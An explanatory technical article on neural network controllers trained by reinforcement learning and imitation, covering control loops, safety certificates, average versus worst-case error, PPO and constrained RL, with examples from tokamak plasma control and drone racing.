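# Neural network controllers from reinforcement learning, demonstrations and lookup tables, and why they come without a safety certificate

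## The control loop and what a safety certificate must prove

A controller is the part of a machine that takes in measurements of the machine's condition and returns the next action. Engineers traditionally write controllers as formulas or rules. In a neural network controller, a neural network maps measurements to actions, and training sets its numerical parameters. Work on these controllers goes back to the 1960s (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*) and revived with faster hardware and deeper networks. Researchers have since built them for driving, drug dosing and keeping aircraft apart.

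Engineers train the network in one of three ways. Reinforcement learning tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network's parameters towards those that yield a higher numerical reward. Learning from demonstrations fits the network to recordings of what an expert did in each situation. Compression trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of an existing controller, often a very large table of precomputed decisions.

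Engineers use neural networks as controllers for several reasons. A model predictive controller plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every time step, which can be too slow for the onboard computer. Engineers typically fit a network to the controller to reduce this computation, as Bemporad (2026) notes in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*. A network can also replace a lookup table that would need too much memory, since a table covering ten measurements at ten levels each has ten billion entries. Reinforcement learning suits machines for which nobody has a model simple enough to design a controller from, because the network can be trained on a simulator or the machine itself. Demonstrations suit tasks that nobody can write a rule for. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes driving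 networks that learn to mimic a person from recorded camera images and steering angles.

All three procedures typically optimise a score averaged over the situations covered in training. A safety certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the machine and its controller running together never reach an unsafe state from any permitted starting state.

### The loop

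Take a self-balancing scooter. Its *state* is the set of numbers that determine what happens next, here the tilt of the board and how fast the tilt is changing. The *action* is the torque of the wheel motor. The *plant* is the thing under control, scooter and rider together, or the equations that stand in for them. The *controller*, also called the policy, is the function that turns the state into a torque, many times a second. With xₜ for the state at step t, uₜ for the action, f for the plant and π for the controller:

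xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where uₜ = π(xₜ)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the *closed loop*, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)). FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a textbook on feedback, calls any systems that form a cycle closed loop, and open loop once something breaks the cycle. Its everyday examples are thermostats and cruise control.

In a control loop, an error affects the inputs that follow, whereas mislabeling one photograph has no effect on the next. If a scooter controller applies the wrong torque, the board tips to an angle it would not otherwise have reached, and the controller has to act from there. We can therefore conclude little about the scooter's behavior from a fact about the network alone. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, therefore separate two kinds of specification.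 "For every tilt between five and ten degrees the torque is forward" is an open-loop property, because it concerns only the network's outputs. "From any start below five degrees, the tilt never passes twenty" is a closed-loop property, because it concerns the state of the plant. Whether it holds depends on the rider's weight as much as on the network.

### What a safety claim has to fix

The claim that a controller is safe has a definite meaning only when its conditions are specified. The formal definition in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes the set of starting states, the unsafe states at each moment, the equations of the plant, the disturbances that may act on it, the length of a time step and the number of steps. The paper adds a set of goal states that every trajectory must reach, which is sensible because a car could otherwise avoid every collision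 by staying parked.

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network on synthetic data that imitates clinicians' decisions. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The researchers proved that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, C_safe, over an unlimited time span. The starting states are patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kg and whose concentration is at or below the limit. The plant is a model that treats the body as one well-mixed volume, in which the concentration from each dose rises, peaks and decays, and the concentrations from successive doses add together.

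With all this in place the proof comes down to one inequality about the network:

c + peak(π(c)) ≤ C_safe, for every c ≤ C_safe

Here c is the concentration at the moment of dosing, π(c) is the dose, and peak gives the highest concentration that this dose would produce on its own. If every dose satisfies the inequality, and the doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, the total concentration stays under the limit after any number of doses. Given the plant model, the open-loop property therefore implies a closed-loop one.

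The single-volume model is also the proof's weak point. Sirman and colleagues chose it to keep the proof tractable, and they say that more accurate models with several compartments exist. The peak also depends on how fast the patient absorbs and clears the drug. If someone enters those rates wrongly, the proof doesn't apply to the patient being treated.

A change in the unsafe set causes a similar problem. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies machines whose surroundings gain an obstacle after deployment. The old proof remains correct only for the surroundings without that obstacle.

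### Three forms of proof

The scooter can be stripped down to a single number, its tilt x, on a scale where the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. Left alone, the tilt grows by a fifth at each step, and the motor's action adds to it. Writing x⁺ for the state one step later, the plant is

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

The controller u = −0.7x turns this into x⁺ = 0.5x. The tilt halves at every step, so a scooter that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The three usual forms of proof are used to show the same thing when it is not obvious.

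**Reachable sets.** Let X₀ be the set of starting states and Xᵤ the set of unsafe ones. The reachable set after t steps, Rₜ, follows from a recursion that Everett sets out:

R₀ = X₀ and Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x)) : x ∈ Rₜ }

The closed loop is safe for T steps if Rₜ ∩ Xᵤ is empty for every t from 0 to T. If disturbances act on the plant, each Rₜ₊₁ must include the outcome of every allowed disturbance. In general, the proof covers only the T steps computed. For the scooter, the sets are [−1, 1], [−0.5, 0.5], [−0.25, 0.25] and so on. Because the second set lies inside the first, all later sets do too, so the proof holds for all time.

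With a neural network in the loop, the exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so software computes larger sets that contain them. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set. If it does contain some, the danger may be real or may only result from the overestimate.

**Barrier functions.** A barrier function B assigns a number to every state, and its sign keeps the reachable states apart from the unsafe ones. In the discrete-time version that Lv and colleagues use, B must meet three conditions for some constant λ between 0 and 1:

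- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀
- B(x) > 0 for every x in Xᵤ
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) for every x outside Xᵤ

The proof is by induction. The first state has B ≤ 0, and by the third condition, whenever a state has B ≤ 0, the next state does too. Every state on the trajectory therefore has B ≤ 0. Since every unsafe state has B > 0, the trajectory never reaches one. *BarrierBench* (2025) credits the theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004).

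For the scooter, B(x) = |x| − 1 with λ = 0.5 works. The third condition becomes 0.5|x| − 1 ≤ 0.5|x| − 0.5, which is true for every x. This proves safety for all time without computing any trajectories. For a complicated plant, it is harder to find B and to check the third condition at every state. Engineers do this with the verification and design methods described in later sections.

**Lyapunov functions** prove stability, meaning that the machine settles at a chosen resting point. A Lyapunov function V behaves like energy in a system with friction. If the resting point is 0, V must satisfy V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than 0. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) gives the continuous-time version, where the last condition becomes dV/dt < 0. For the scooter, V(x) = x² works because one step turns x² into 0.25x².

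Stability and safety are separate claims, but a proof of stability can also establish safety. Because the Lyapunov function V never increases, a state that starts in a region of the form V(x) ≤ c stays there. If that region contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, then V(x) − c is a barrier function. For the scooter, the region with c = 1 is the safe set.

### Average error against worst-case error

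Now suppose that engineers train a network to copy the controller u = −0.7x. Call its error at state x e(x), so that the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x). If the error is at most ε in size at every state in the safe set, then

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + ε ≤ 0.5 + ε

and the scooter stays safe as long as ε ≤ 0.5. The barrier function gives the same limit.

That allowance is large because the original controller halves the tilt at each step. The gentler controller u = −0.2x gives x⁺ = x, which also never leaves the safe set, but a copy whose output is 0.001 too high at x = 1 sends the state to 1.001, outside the set. So small approximation errors alone do not generally guarantee that a system respects its constraints or stays stable, as *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*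 (2026) addresses this by designing the original controller to tolerate a prescribed error, then showing that the network's error stays within that limit.

Other imperfections count against the same allowance. If gusts of wind can shift the tilt by up to w per step, safety needs ε + w ≤ 0.5. If the plant's true growth factor is 1.8 instead of 1.2, even a perfect copy fails, because the tilt then grows at every step (x⁺ = 1.1x). Errors too small to break safety can still break stability. For example, a constant error of 0.1 leaves the scooter safe but makes it settle at a tilt of 0.2 instead of 0.

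All of this depends on a bound that holds at *every* state. Training usually reports an average. Take a network that copies the controller exactly, except for tilts between 0.900 and 0.902, where it outputs +0.1. At x = 0.901 the correct action is about −0.63, so the error there is about 0.73. The faulty strip makes up a thousandth of the safe set. With all tilts weighted equally, the root mean squared error is therefore about 0.73 × √0.001, or 0.023. On a test report that looks excellent. But from 0.901 the next state is

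1.2 × 0.901 + 0.1 ≈ 1.18

and the scooter is on the ground. Compare a second network whose output is too high by 0.4 everywhere. Its root mean squared error is about 17 times larger, and it never leaves the safe set. Anyone who chose between the two by average error would pick the one that crashes.

The flawed network also shows why a safety claim has to specify its starting states, disturbances and time span. From any start with |x| ≤ 0.8 and no wind, the tilt is at most 0.4 after one step and never comes near the strip, so the network is safe under those conditions. With gusts of up to 0.46 per step, the largest reachable tilt grows to 0.86, then 0.89, then 0.905, so the tilt can reach the strip on the third step. The network is therefore safe for three steps from these starts, but not for four.

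Four units of the most common type, the ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, can add such a spike to a neural network, with arbitrarily steep edges. Milder spikes occur in ordinary training. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, fitted a network to a wavy function of one variable using 1,000 evenly distributed random samples. The average error was 0.0028 and the worst was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large. Bemporad concludes that training should minimise the worst-case error directly, and that engineers should measure it afterwards over the whole input region.

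### Why universal approximation does not help

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any accuracy, given enough hidden units. For every continuous g and every ε > 0, there is a network N with |N(x) − g(x)| < ε at every x in the region. This is the right kind of accuracy because the bound holds at every point, so the theorem can seem to make the worry unnecessary.

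So the theorem guarantees that some network copies the scooter's controller to within 0.5, or to within 0.0001. The network with the spike exists too, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will produce. Hornik and colleagues attribute failures in practice to "inadequate learning", too few hidden units, or a partly random target. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the theorem gives neither the number of neurons needed nor a way to find good parameters.

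The guarantee is weaker for controllers whose output jumps, such as a table that switches from "climb" to "descend". For these, Hornik and colleagues measure closeness by probability, so two functions are close if they differ noticeably only on a rare set of inputs. If all tilts are equally likely, the network with the spike is within about 0.001 of the correct controller by this measure.

More training data is of limited help in guaranteeing a small worst-case error. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) considers functions that the learner knows only to be well approximated by some network. Any method that learns such functions from sampled values needs on the order of ε⁻ᵈ samples to guarantee a worst-case error of ε, where d is the number of inputs. Berner and colleagues give explicit numbers for a similar result.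 For ReLU networks with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, guaranteeing an error of 1/1024 would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe, even if the learner chooses each sample based on the previous ones. Achieving mean-square accuracy requires a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

These results apply to the hardest function in a broad class, and engineers often know more about their target. If the error of the scooter network cannot change faster than 2 units per unit of tilt, then checking it on a grid with spacing 0.01 finds the worst-case error to within 0.01. Bemporad uses a slope bound of this sort to show that a long enough search comes within any chosen tolerance of the true maximum. But the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs, from about 200 for one input at that spacing to about 300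 billion for five. The alternative to treating the network as a black box is to use its weights, all of which its owner has. Verification software can use them to bound the output over a whole region of states at once.

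## Training a controller by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the only one of the three ways to train a controller that needs no examples of correct actions. Two research systems illustrate the procedure on real hardware. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network to shape the plasma in a fusion experiment. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained Swift, a drone that raced human champions. Newer systems have since succeeded both, but they follow much the same steps.

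### Writing the task as a decision process

Engineers start by writing the task as a Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a probability distribution over starting states. For the scooter, the states are tilts and tilt rates, the actions are motor torques, and the transition probabilities combine the plant's equations with the chance of a gust. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

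During training the controller acts partly at random, because otherwise it would never try anything new. π(u | x) is the probability that it chooses action u in state x. Its score is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over starting states, disturbances and the controller's random choices.

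A certificate covers every state in a set of starting states, whereas J weights each one by its probability, so a dangerous but rare starting state hardly affects J. Discounting similarly reduces the weight of dangers that lie further ahead. Degrave and colleagues used γ = 0.99 with a control step of 0.1 milliseconds, so a penalty 1,000 steps away, or a tenth of a second, is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004. Its weight grows as it gets closer, but by then the controller may be unable to avoid it.

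The Markov property is also an assumption. The controller's measurements may leave out something that affects what happens next. Sensors and power supplies have delays, for instance, so the effect of an action can depend on commands from a few steps earlier. Kaufmann and colleagues included the previous action among Swift's inputs, but nothing in the procedure proves that such additions are enough.

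### Choosing a reward

The reward expresses the goal as a number at every step. Swift's reward has four terms:

r = progress + camera + smoothness − crash

The progress term is proportional to how much closer the drone has come to the next gate since the previous step. The camera term rewards pointing the camera at that gate, which helps the drone estimate its position. The smoothness term discourages abrupt commands. The crash term is 5 if the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted area, and 0 otherwise. A crash also ends the episode, so the drone loses any progress reward it would have earned later.

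Engineers use these terms instead of simply rewarding a won race because a controller rewarded only for reaching its goal often never earns a reward to learn from. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, where a simulated robot arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They first gave a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else. When both bricks started on the table, random movements practically never produced a stack, and the arm learned nothing.

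So they added partial rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it, and 1 for stacking it. The arm earned the lifting reward when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they reasoned was possible only if the arm was holding it. In one version, the trained arm flipped the brick over instead. The software had calculated the reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and flipping presumably raised that point without any grasp. In another version, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. In a third, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

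Popov and colleagues corrected the rewards, and the trained controllers stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. The mistakes did little harm because everything took place in simulation, and they were easy to spot because the arm failed at its task. A reward that favors the wrong behavior in only one situation out of thousands would be much harder to notice.

A loosely specified reward can also produce a good result. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded only the plasma's position and current, training produced a controller that made the plasma less elongated, which the reward had not specified, and this eliminated the vertical instability. In both the brick and plasma examples, training finds behavior that scores well, and whether people like the result depends on what they left out of the reward.

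Some researchers have since tied the reward more closely to the goal. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), a drone earns its reward only by finishing a lap before its opponent, and it learns to fly fast and tactically without a progress term as a stand-in for winning. This reward accounts for safety only to the extent that drones that crash tend to lose.

### Building the simulator

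A controller fails often while it learns and needs a lot of practice, so engineers do most of the training in a simulator. Swift's first round of training took 100 million interactions, which 100 simulated drones completed in 50 minutes on a workstation. The plasma simulator was far slower, so Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies in parallel, generally for one to three days.

The simulator is never identical to the machine. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the software draws the plant's uncertain parameters at random at the start of each episode and hides them from the controller, so the controller has to cope with all the values drawn. Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's resistivity, pressure and current distribution within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also simulated sensor noise and delays, and drew a random offset for the power supplies.

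On the scooter, randomisation might draw the growth factor from between 1.0 and 1.4 instead of fixing it at 1.2. The controller u = −0.7x then gives between x⁺ = 0.3x and x⁺ = 0.7x, so the scooter is safe for every factor in that range. This controller failed earlier at a factor of 1.8, which is outside the range.

Even within the randomised range, training tries only a sample of the possible parameter combinations. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, randomised 30 parameters of a racing drone, most of them by 40% or more for most of their networks. Setting each of the 30 to either its highest or lowest value already gives about a billion combinations. The expected return averages over parameter combinations as well as starting states, so a controller can score well and still fail on a few of them.

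To build Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues trained a first controller in simulation, flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds in total, and recorded how the drone's accelerations and position estimates differed from those in the simulator. They fitted statistical models to these differences, added the models to the simulator and trained the controller for another 20 million interactions. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise, Swift's controller completed the track, whereas a controller trained with domain randomisation could not finish a lap. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, since only Swift had access to the real data. The other methods improved when given the same model of the sensor noise, but only Swift's controller finished reliably.

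Fifty seconds of flight show the simulator's errors on that track and in that lighting. Kaufmann and colleagues say the system can fail if the surroundings look different from those in training.

### Improving the network

With the simulator in place, an algorithm can start to improve the weights. Swift's was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. The plasma controller used a relative of it. PPO repeats the following steps:

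1. Run the current controller in many simulators for a fixed number of steps, and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate the *advantage* A of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. A second network, the critic, predicts the expected return V(x) from each state. The simplest estimate of the advantage is r + γV(x⁺) − V(x).
3. Change the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
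4. Collect new data with the new controller.

The basic rule for step 3 is the policy gradient. It moves the weights in the direction

g = average of A · ∇log π(u | x)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and the average runs over the recorded steps. Data are expensive, so engineers would like to make many such moves with the same batch. Schulman and colleagues found that this often changes the controller so much that it stops working. PPO therefore limits how far each batch can move it. Let π′ be the new controller, π the one that collected the data, and ρ = π′(u | x) / π(u | x) the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the recorded action. PPO maximises

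L = average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here clip replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small constant such as 0.2.

Suppose the scooter's controller chose a certain torque with probability 0.10, and this worked out well. Raising the probability increases L until the probability reaches 0.12. After that L stays flat, so raising it further with this batch gains nothing. If the torque worked out badly, lowering the probability increases L only until the probability reaches 0.08. Because L takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping never limits how far L falls when an update moves a probability in the wrong direction. If an update cuts the probability of a good torque to 0.05, L falls by the full amount.

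Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the update on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random controller scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version without clipping or any other limit averaged −0.39.

Clipping makes training steadier, but it doesn't guarantee that a controller improves. L is a cautious version of an estimate that is accurate only while the new controller stays close to the old one. Theory guarantees improvement for a related update that limits the controller's largest change across all states. Practical algorithms limit the average change instead, because the largest change is too hard to compute.

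Stronger results exist for small problems, where Q-learning can store in a table an estimate of future reward for every pair of state and action. If there are finitely many pairs, the estimates converge to the correct values as long as the software keeps trying every pair and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. The proof depends on each pair having its own entry. In a network, correcting the estimate for one tilt also changes the estimates for others, and they can oscillate or diverge. Schulman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Q-learning with approximations such as networks fails on many simple problems and "is poorly understood". Even convergence wouldn't establish safety, because the controller it produces would have the best expected return but wouldn't necessarily be safe.

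The data also come from a small part of the state space. Under a good controller the scooter's tilt halves at every step, so nearly all the recorded states are close to upright. The network described earlier goes wrong only for tilts between 0.900 and 0.902. If episodes start at uniformly random tilts, about one in a thousand starts in that range, and otherwise only a large gust or an unusual random action takes the scooter there. As the controller improves, the scooter comes near failure less often, so training collects the least data from the states where mistakes are most serious.

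Engineers can counter this by choosing the starting states. Kaufmann and colleagues started each simulated drone at a random gate, in a slightly altered version of a state recorded there earlier. Popov and colleagues started some episodes partway through a successful stack, and the arm then learned the task even with a simple reward of 1 for a finished stack. Deliberate searches for failures during testing can find more of the neglected states, but none of these methods covers all of them.

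### The cost of a rare crash

Even if training finds the controller with the highest expected return, that controller may crash.

Suppose each crash deducts 100 points from a controller's reward. One controller never crashes. Another crashes once in 10,000 episodes but takes a slightly faster line, which earns it 0.02 more points per episode before crash penalties. Crashes reduce its expected reward by 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 points per episode, so it still averages 0.01 points more than the controller that never crashes. Given this objective, the training algorithm correctly favors the controller that sometimes crashes.

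Raising the crash penalty makes crashes rarer, but any finite penalty still lets a controller make up for some crash risk with a higher score. With a penalty C, a gain of g per episode outweighs any crash probability below g / C. At 200 points the two controllers tie, and at 1,000 the safe one scores well above the other. But at 1,000 points, a third controller that crashes once in 100,000 episodes for the same gain of 0.02 would lose only 0.01 to crashes, so it would beat the safe one.

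Very large penalties also hinder learning. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle, with a penalty for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot left the safe zone very often. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward, since a robot can avoid penalties by doing very little.

Training might also never encounter the crash. The rival controller has about a 90% chance of completing a batch of 1,000 episodes without crashing, and a batch without a crash shows only its speed advantage. Swift's 100 million interactions amount to about 67,000 episodes of the full 1,500 steps. A one-in-10,000 crash would occur about seven times in that many episodes, mostly with earlier versions of the controller.

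### Limits on expected cost

The usual reply to the averaging problem is constrained reinforcement learning, which takes safety out of the reward. Engineers define a separate cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and set a limit d on its expected total. The algorithm then looks for the controller that

maximises J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C is calculated like J, but from costs instead of rewards. Achiam and colleagues developed the first general-purpose algorithm of this kind to come with guarantees of near-satisfaction during training as well as at the end. That is useful when a robot learns on real hardware.

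This improves on a penalty because people can state an acceptable failure rate directly instead of guessing what size of penalty would produce it. But J_C is an average too. Without discounting, if the cost is 1 for an episode with a crash and 0 otherwise, J_C is the probability of a crash. A limit of 0.0001 therefore allows a controller that crashes, on average, once in 10,000 episodes.

A limit of zero would in principle rule out crashes, because the expected cost is exactly zero only if crashes have probability zero. But the algorithm can't check this, because it estimates J_C from sampled episodes, and most batches of 1,000 episodes from the crashing controller would give an estimate of exactly zero.

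The theoretical guarantee has slack as well. Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact update

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γα / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the average change in the controller, and α is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new controller's actions change the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400α. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so once α is above about 0.07, the bound exceeds the largest possible cost and is useless. In practice, software solves the update only approximately, which weakens the guarantee further.

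The algorithm worked as intended in simulated experiments, in which Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in circles within a safe zone or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. On the simplest tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit rather than below it. They also added a safety margin by including the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state in the cost, which generally improved compliance. Ruling out failure altogether requires a proof, or a shield that overrides unsafe actions. A later section describes how engineers combine these with reinforcement learning.

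### Freezing the network: plasma control in TCV

When training ends, engineers freeze the weights and remove the randomness. During training, Degrave and colleagues' network produced a bell-shaped distribution over voltages, but on the machine they used only the mean. The frozen controller is a fixed function, so it can be verified. It differs slightly from the randomized controller whose average return the algorithm was raising, so the researchers monitored the fixed version separately.

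TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. Engineers conventionally design a separate controller for each of several quantities, including the plasma's vertical position and its current, and have to redo much of the work when the target shape changes. Degrave and colleagues replaced these controllers with a single network. It took in about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with the targets, and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second, with 50 microseconds for each calculation.

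The researchers did not adjust the networks' weights after training. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over to the network after just under a tenth of a second. In the basic test, the network raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and brought it back for a safe shutdown. The root mean squared errors were 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 cm in the shape, within the 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm that the researchers considered reasonable. Other networks produced more difficult shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

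This is strong evidence that controllers can transfer from a simulator to a machine with little margin for error. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because the errors are averages over a small number of experiments that each lasted a second or two at most. In training, the simulation stopped with a large penalty whenever the plasma approached a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that can damage a tokamak. But Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For machines that can't tolerate disruptions, they recommend a protective layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

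### How Swift lost

Swift raced on a 75-metre track with seven gates, against three champions who had practised there for a week. A perception system turned camera images and motion measurements into estimates of the drone's state and the next gate's position. A network with two layers of 128 units took these estimates and the previous action as input, 31 numbers in all, and output commands for the total thrust and the rates of rotation. A conventional low-level controller converted these commands into motor signals.

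Swift won 15 of 25 races, including a majority against each pilot, and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost eight races, nearly a third of the total, after collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate. It lost only two because it was slower.

The collisions with opponents follow from the design, because none of the 31 inputs and no term of the reward described the other drone. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, even when it had a clear lead, while the human pilots could slow down to reduce the risk of a crash. They also had not trained it to recover after a crash, which human pilots can do if the drone still flies. The reward did penalise hitting gates, so those collisions may instead come from errors of perception, from flying with small margins to save time, or from both.

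### Successors in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology knocked out three human world champions in a row at a competition in Abu Dhabi. Bahnam and colleagues describe its design, which used a single camera and a network that commanded the motors directly, 500 times a second, without the conventional low-level controller that Swift had. None of the three humans recorded a finishing time in those heats, and the drone didn't record one in the final either.

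The team trained several networks, and the faster ones were less robust. The most reliable completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, and most of the mishaps were due to development or hardware problems. Average lap times in simulation closely matched the real ones. Crash rates matched less well, because the simulator did not accurately model the errors in vision-based position estimates that caused some real crashes. The drone had no way to avoid other drones, and it came third in a four-drone race. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the networks receive their opponents' positions, but from a motion-capture system installed around the track.

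Fusion researchers have kept more conventional engineering around the network. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, gave a network control of only the plasma's vertical position. Of 251 recent discharges on that machine, 38% ended in a disruption, mostly through vertical displacement. The network took over for limited periods in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable to the conventional controller's, with less control effort from the coil. The researchers added an integral term, which accumulates past errors and corrects for them, to compensate for differences between the simulator and the machine. Such a term can remove a constant offset, like the one that left the scooter settled at a tilt of 0.2, but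 it doesn't bound the worst case.

Work on other tokamaks is under way. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to DIII-D, an American machine. In *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, gHale (2026) reports five successful experiments with PACMAN, a Princeton framework in which machine learning makes the fast decisions and people set the goals.

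Designers of legged robots plan for falls. The humanoid in *ReLoco* (2026) walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes in total without falling, using a network that was not adjusted after simulation. The researchers also kicked it 47 times while it stood. It stayed up five times, fell 34 times with the network still running, and triggered the hardware protection immediately the other eight times. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid walked over stairs and flat ground for four minutes without falling, though the paper also shows a robot slipping on the edge of a stair.

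*Robot Crash Course* (2025) calls falling "an inevitable possibility" for legged robots and trains a network to fall softly. *SafeFall* (2025) adds two components to an existing walking controller: one predicts falls, and the other moves the robot to limit the damage. To train them, the researchers identified six causes of failure in hardware tests, such as sensor drift and slipping feet, and simulated 81,920 trajectories that each combined one to three of them. A fall with another cause may differ from those the predictor was trained on, so this safeguard, like the walking controller, depends on what its training data covers.

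## Training a controller from demonstrations

For many tasks, it is easier to demonstrate good behavior than to write a reward for it. Almost any driver can show how to follow a lane, but a reward that covered all of driving would leave far more loopholes than the brick-stacking arm found. Learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, trains a network to copy an expert instead of maximizing a reward. However, the network learns only from situations the expert got into, which rarely include trouble if the expert is good.

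### Behavior cloning

The simplest method is behavior cloning, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace back to 1964. It has three steps:

1. Record the expert doing the task, as a list of pairs (x, a), where x is the state and a is the action the expert took in it.
2. Fit a network π to the pairs, for example by minimising the average of (π(x) − a)².
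3. Freeze the weights and connect the network to the machine.

Step 2 is the same supervised learning that trains a network to label photographs, and it needs no simulator or trial and error. But the average in step 2 covers only states recorded while the expert was in control, whereas in step 3 the copy's own actions determine the states.

Suppose the scooter's expert is the controller u = −0.7x, and every recording starts within 0.2 of upright on a windless day. The tilt halves at each step, so no recording contains a tilt above 0.2. Suppose also that a copy matches the expert exactly up to 0.2 and outputs −0.14 for all larger tilts. Its error is zero on these recordings and on any new ones made the same way. If a gust pushes the tilt to 0.8, the expert would bring it back to 0.4 in one step. With the copy, the next tilt is 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.14 = 0.82, then 0.84, then 0.87, and the scooter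 leaves the safe set on the seventh step.

### From ALVINN to PilotNet

This problem came up early in research on road driving. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a small network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University using a camera and a laser rangefinder. The first version learned from 1,200 simulated road images and drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on images recorded while a person drove, but warned that examples of accurate driving alone would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake.

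Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the later version, which learned from a person's driving in about five minutes. To supply the examples of recovery that the person's driving lacked, software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres off its line or up to 6 degrees askew. The software paired each altered image with a steering direction that would bring the van back. The network then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for stretches of up to half a mile.

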